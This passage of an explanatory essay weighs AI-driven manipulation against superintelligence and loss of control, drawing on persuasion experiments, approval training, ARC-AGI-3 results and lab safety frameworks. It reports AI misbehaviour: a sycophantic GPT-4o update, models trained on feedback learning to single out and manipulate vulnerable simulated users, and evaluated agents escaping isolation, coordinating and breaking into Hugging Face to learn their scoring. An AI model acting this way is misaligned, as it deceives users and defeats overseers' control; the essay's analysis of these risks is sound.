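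Such an owner would still face limits. Most conversations are not about politics, and *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep reading little political news even as AI use spreads. Vargiu and Nai point out that rival messages compete for the same voters. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that participants in the voter experiments knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. A chatbot that slipped a political slant into everyday answers might meet less resistance, or it might have little effect because it said so little about politics. The experiments tested open persuasion, so they cannot show which of these would happen.

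There is less evidence from real influence operations than from experiments, and so far it doesn't show large effects. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert operations that used its models to write posts and comments, and that the models had not helped any of them reach a meaningfully larger audience. At the end of 2025, AISI still saw little evidence of anyone using conversational AI for malicious persuasion at scale. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* predicts that AI will mainly help groups with few resources, by making content cheaper to produce and people easier to monitor. It also warns that governments may build their preferred narratives into the models themselves. It is too early to know what effect chatbots had on the vote in the November 2026 US elections. The experiments test persuasion once someone is already talking to a chatbot, and there is little sign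 that hostile actors had started such conversations in large numbers by the end of 2025.

### Training on approval

The nearest thing to Chollet's loop in everyday chatbots is training on human approval, which has no political aim. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, or collect users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They train a second model to predict this approval, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree. As with a feed that maximises engagement, this can happen without anyone intending it.

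OpenAI ran into this problem on 25 April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It began to withdraw the update three days later. The company said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Some of its testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead. Users and the press noticed the flattery within days because it was crude and everyone received it.

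Manipulation would be harder to notice if it targeted only some users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained LLMs on the approval of simulated users played by other LLMs. Some of these users rewarded harmful answers. One trained model told a fictional recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the week. When only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. No one had given the models a profile of these users or told them to look for weaknesses. Of all the experiments here, this one comes closest to what Chollet described, although real people may not reward a chatbot the way simulated ones do.

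Training of this kind pushes each user further towards what that user already thinks or wants, so it would not give an operator control over what people believe. It does reproduce one of the five vulnerabilities on Chollet's list, the use of approval to strengthen a belief, with the approval coming from the software instead of other users. The voter experiments give a rough idea of how strong the political effect might be. People who talked with a chatbot favouring their own candidate became slightly more supportive of that candidate, as Nature Asia reports, while those who talked with a chatbot favouring the other side shifted more.

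## Was manipulation a greater danger than superintelligence?

Feeds have shifted opinions slightly and chatbots have shifted them more, but neither has given anyone control over what a population believes. Manipulation could still be the AI danger most worth worrying about if superintelligence is very distant or never comes. Ranking manipulation above superintelligence could mean that it would arrive sooner, is more likely to happen at all, or would do more harm.

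Chollet clearly meant that the danger from manipulation would arrive sooner, since it did not require superintelligence. His doubts about an intelligence explosion also gave him a reason to think it more likely. He said much less about which would be worse, since he had declined to predict AI's long-term dangers.

### The dispute over an intelligence explosion

Chollet had published his doubts in November 2017, four months before the thread, in the essay "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion". The intelligence explosion hypothesis assumes that building a better AI is a problem that a capable AI could solve.

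On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019, Chollet objected that this treats intelligence as a property of a brain on its own, like the height of a building. He thinks intelligence comes from a brain, a body and an environment working together, and that much of people's intelligence lies outside their heads, in books, computers and other people. Einstein made his discoveries because a genius met a big problem at the right time. Otherwise he might have stayed a patent clerk, as Chollet believes many equally gifted people do. A better brain therefore need not achieve more, because improving one part of such a system exposes a new bottleneck in another.

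Chollet accepted that systems can improve themselves. In science, for example, discoveries lead to better instruments and computers, which speed up further discoveries. Yet he argued that science makes only linear progress while consuming exponentially growing resources. He cited the physicist Michael Nielsen, who had asked experts to rate the significance of major discoveries over the past century or so and found no upward trend. Chollet took the steep rise in papers and patents as a sign of how many people work in science. The first researchers in a field make the easy discoveries, and later ones must work harder for smaller results.

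In *Quickies*, a 2017 post on his blog, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson found some valuable criticisms in Chollet's essay but nothing close to a proof of impossibility. The essay had relied on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that no method can beat brute-force search on random instances of an optimisation problem. Aaronson called the theorem trivial and a poor guide to the limits of AI, because the problems people want AI to solve are not random. Chollet had also argued that people of extraordinary intelligence do not achieve equally extraordinary things, and Aaronson offered von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples. He thought Chollet's certainty was as unjustified as that of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who was nearly certain of the opposite.

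The computer scientist Boaz Barak was more sympathetic. He agreed that the people who changed history rarely did so through intelligence alone, and he disliked talk of AI as a new species. But he thought Chollet was wrong about science. In his view, it has been accelerating because scientists use its results to make more progress. For example, physicists run computer simulations, and quantum physics helps engineers build better computers. He added that a simulated population of average humans would speed up discovery if it were large and fast enough.

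The central question is whether research gets harder faster than advances increase the capacity to do it. Suppose each step takes twice as much work as the last. If society doubles the resources it gives to science every ten years, science advances one step every ten years, which is the linear progress Chollet described. If AI does the research, each step also increases the capacity available for the next. If a step triples that capacity, the next step takes two thirds as long, and progress keeps accelerating until something else runs short, such as chips or electricity. If a step raises capacity by only half, the next step takes a third longer, and progress slows down. The history of science doesn't show which case applies to AI, because much of the past growth in resources came from hiring more people, whereas AI could run more copies of itself.

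Even if Chollet was right to doubt an intelligence explosion, superintelligence could still arrive through steady progress. Barak rejected the usual story of a conscious machine turning on its makers, but still saw "a nontrivial chance" of a technology that might eventually destroy humanity.

### Chollet's later view and his own tests

In an August 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Chollet said he had shortened his estimate for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability, from about ten years to about five. He had left Google in late 2024 and founded a laboratory, Ndea, with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop to build AGI. His shorter estimate weakens any ranking of the two dangers that relies on powerful AI being far away, but it is compatible with his case against an intelligence explosion, since AGI might arrive and then improve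 gradually.

He also designs the ARC-AGI tests, which measure how well AI handles problems unlike any it has seen before. ARC Prize, the foundation he and Knoop started, runs them. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version as a set of turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Humans can solve all of the games. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026.

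Part of the difficulty lay in the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Under ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) argued in July that this made OpenAI's models look worse than they were. When the company let GPT-5.6 Sol retain its earlier reasoning and condense long histories, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

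Alongside the standard scores, ARC Prize has since reported scores with a "provider adapter", which retains reasoning in this way. The September results are in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and those the foundation released on 4 December are in Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Results released | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
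| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | no score given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6 Astra's September scores are its best under each harness, and they came from runs with different settings for how long the model reasons. The standard run cost about $26,000 and the adapter run about $19,000. According to ARC Prize, the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

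*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) drew attention to the gap between the two scores, but its title overstates the harness's role. According to ARC Prize, the adapter preserves the model's own reasoning and supplies no rules or hints about the games. Human players also remember their earlier moves. The standard harness is still the fairer way to compare companies because it treats every model alike.

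Entrants in ARC Prize's public competition, whose programs had to run offline, made similar progress on the previous version of the test, ARC-AGI-2. The winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. On ARC-AGI-3 the best entrant reached 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed.

Chollet argues that anyone who believes AGI is possible should expect an AGI to solve ARC-AGI-3, because ordinary people can. But a system that solves ARC-AGI-3 isn't necessarily an AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and a set of games covers only some of those skills. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can create new ideas as well as apply known ones.

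Mathematics gives a better idea of how far AI has come. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. OpenAI produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves under an outside force. ARC Prize's organisers concluded that AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally.

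So AI without a human body or life can do some of the hardest intellectual work, which Chollet's account of intelligence gave little reason to expect. But mathematics has unusually few bottlenecks. A computer can check a proof, whereas a new drug needs trials that take years. Chollet allowed in 2019 that ability might grow explosively "to some extent" within a specific field, and the proofs fit that exception. They make superintelligence look much closer than it did in 2018, but they don't show that AI can already outperform people at almost all intellectual work or that each advance in AI will speed up the next.

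AI seems to have improved more slowly at persuasion than on ARC-AGI-3. The best ARC-AGI-3 score under the standard harness rose from below 1% to 81.2% between March and December 2026. Chatbots showed no comparable gain in persuasiveness between August and November 2025. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and the one for persuasion is short, but it runs against the expectation that better AI would make manipulation the leading danger.

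### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was evaluating the agents' hacking skills at the time. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, found in an investigation published in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

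None of these agents was superintelligent. The break-in shows that developers can begin to lose control of AI, in the sense that it acts against their intentions in ways they fail to prevent, with existing technology. Chollet thought manipulation could also begin with existing technology.

This incident was still far from a catastrophe. The agents' apparent aim was narrow, and breaking into one company's systems is very different from escaping human control for good. Developers may also be able to train such behaviour away. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test, based on the incident, that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it exceeds its permitted scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. That is a large improvement on a known failure, but it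 gives less assurance about failures nobody has thought to test for.

### Who ranks which danger first?

Chollet's ranking still has prominent supporters. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, puts AI's influence on how people think and vote ahead of other risks. His view is easiest to defend for the next few years, since the companies behind popular chatbots already have an audience. Mensch has a commercial interest in the argument, as Chollet did at Google. Mistral markets itself as a European alternative to the large American laboratories, so customers who fear the influence of a few American chatbots have a reason to buy from it.

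Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped establish deep learning, emphasizes the risk of extinction. In 2023 he and the heads of several leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He told The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that machines much smarter than people would compete with humanity if they had the goal of preserving themselves. He argued that even a 1% chance of a catastrophe such as extinction would be unacceptable.

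Mensch and Bengio can both be right if Mensch is talking about which harm will come first and Bengio about which would be worst. Bengio weighs each harm by its probability, so a small chance of extinction can outweigh the near-certain but slight distortion of elections. His argument doesn't establish that the chance of extinction is as high as 1%, and nobody has a reliable way to measure it.

People often misjudge which danger is more likely by comparing a mild form of one with an extreme form of the other. Some manipulation is already happening, if that includes feeds that shift opinion without anyone intending it, and AI agents have already slipped out of their developers' control. Control over a whole population's beliefs and permanent loss of control over AI both remain hypothetical. Evidence since 2018 has strengthened the case for worrying about permanent loss of control more than about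 mass control of belief, because AI's general ability has advanced so far while the measured effects on opinion have stayed moderate.

Extinction is worse than anything Chollet described, because no one can recover from it. Manipulation would come closer in severity if it could become permanent. A government that controlled its citizens' beliefs could keep them from ever wanting to replace it. But that would require far stronger and longer-lasting effects than any experiment has found.

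### How the laboratories treat manipulation

OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions in 2025. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework, its policy for catastrophic risks, in December 2023. That version tracked four categories of risk: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025, saying it would address the problem through its rules for how models behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

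The revised framework reserved tracking for risks that met several conditions. The harm had to be severe, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The danger Chollet described fits these conditions badly because it would build up over years, and its main harm, the loss of independent judgement, is hard to count in deaths or dollars. It could still be important, since the policy was designed around sudden disasters.

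Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, in September 2025. The new threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, over the course of people's interactions with the model, causing severe harm. This is closer to Chollet's fear, since it covers repeated influence as well as single messages. But the threshold still depends on what a model can do, so a feed that uses much simpler software to nudge millions of people a little could do harm without reaching it.

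### Do the two dangers compete?

The two dangers compete for attention, money and researchers, and Chollet treated them as rivals in his tweet about the "one AI risk" to worry about. But they also overlap. An AI pursuing its own goals might need people to give it access, money or protection, and it could try to persuade them. Bengio has warned of this, pointing out that models learn from human language and behaviour. Manipulation would then be one way for people to lose control of AI. Hacking is another, and is how the agents at Hugging Face got in.

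The two dangers can also have the same cause. A feed that maximises engagement may promote quarrels that its engineers never wanted, and agents rewarded for a high score may attack the system that scores them. In both cases developers gave software a measurable target in place of what they wanted. Better ways of specifying and checking objectives would help with both dangers.

Chollet's remedy, letting users set an algorithm's objective, would protect them from a company or government that wants to steer them, but only if the software does what they ask. It would therefore not prevent the loss of control that Bengio describes. An AI that obeyed its owner perfectly would remove that danger, but it could make the one Chollet feared worse, since the owner might order it to manipulate everyone else.
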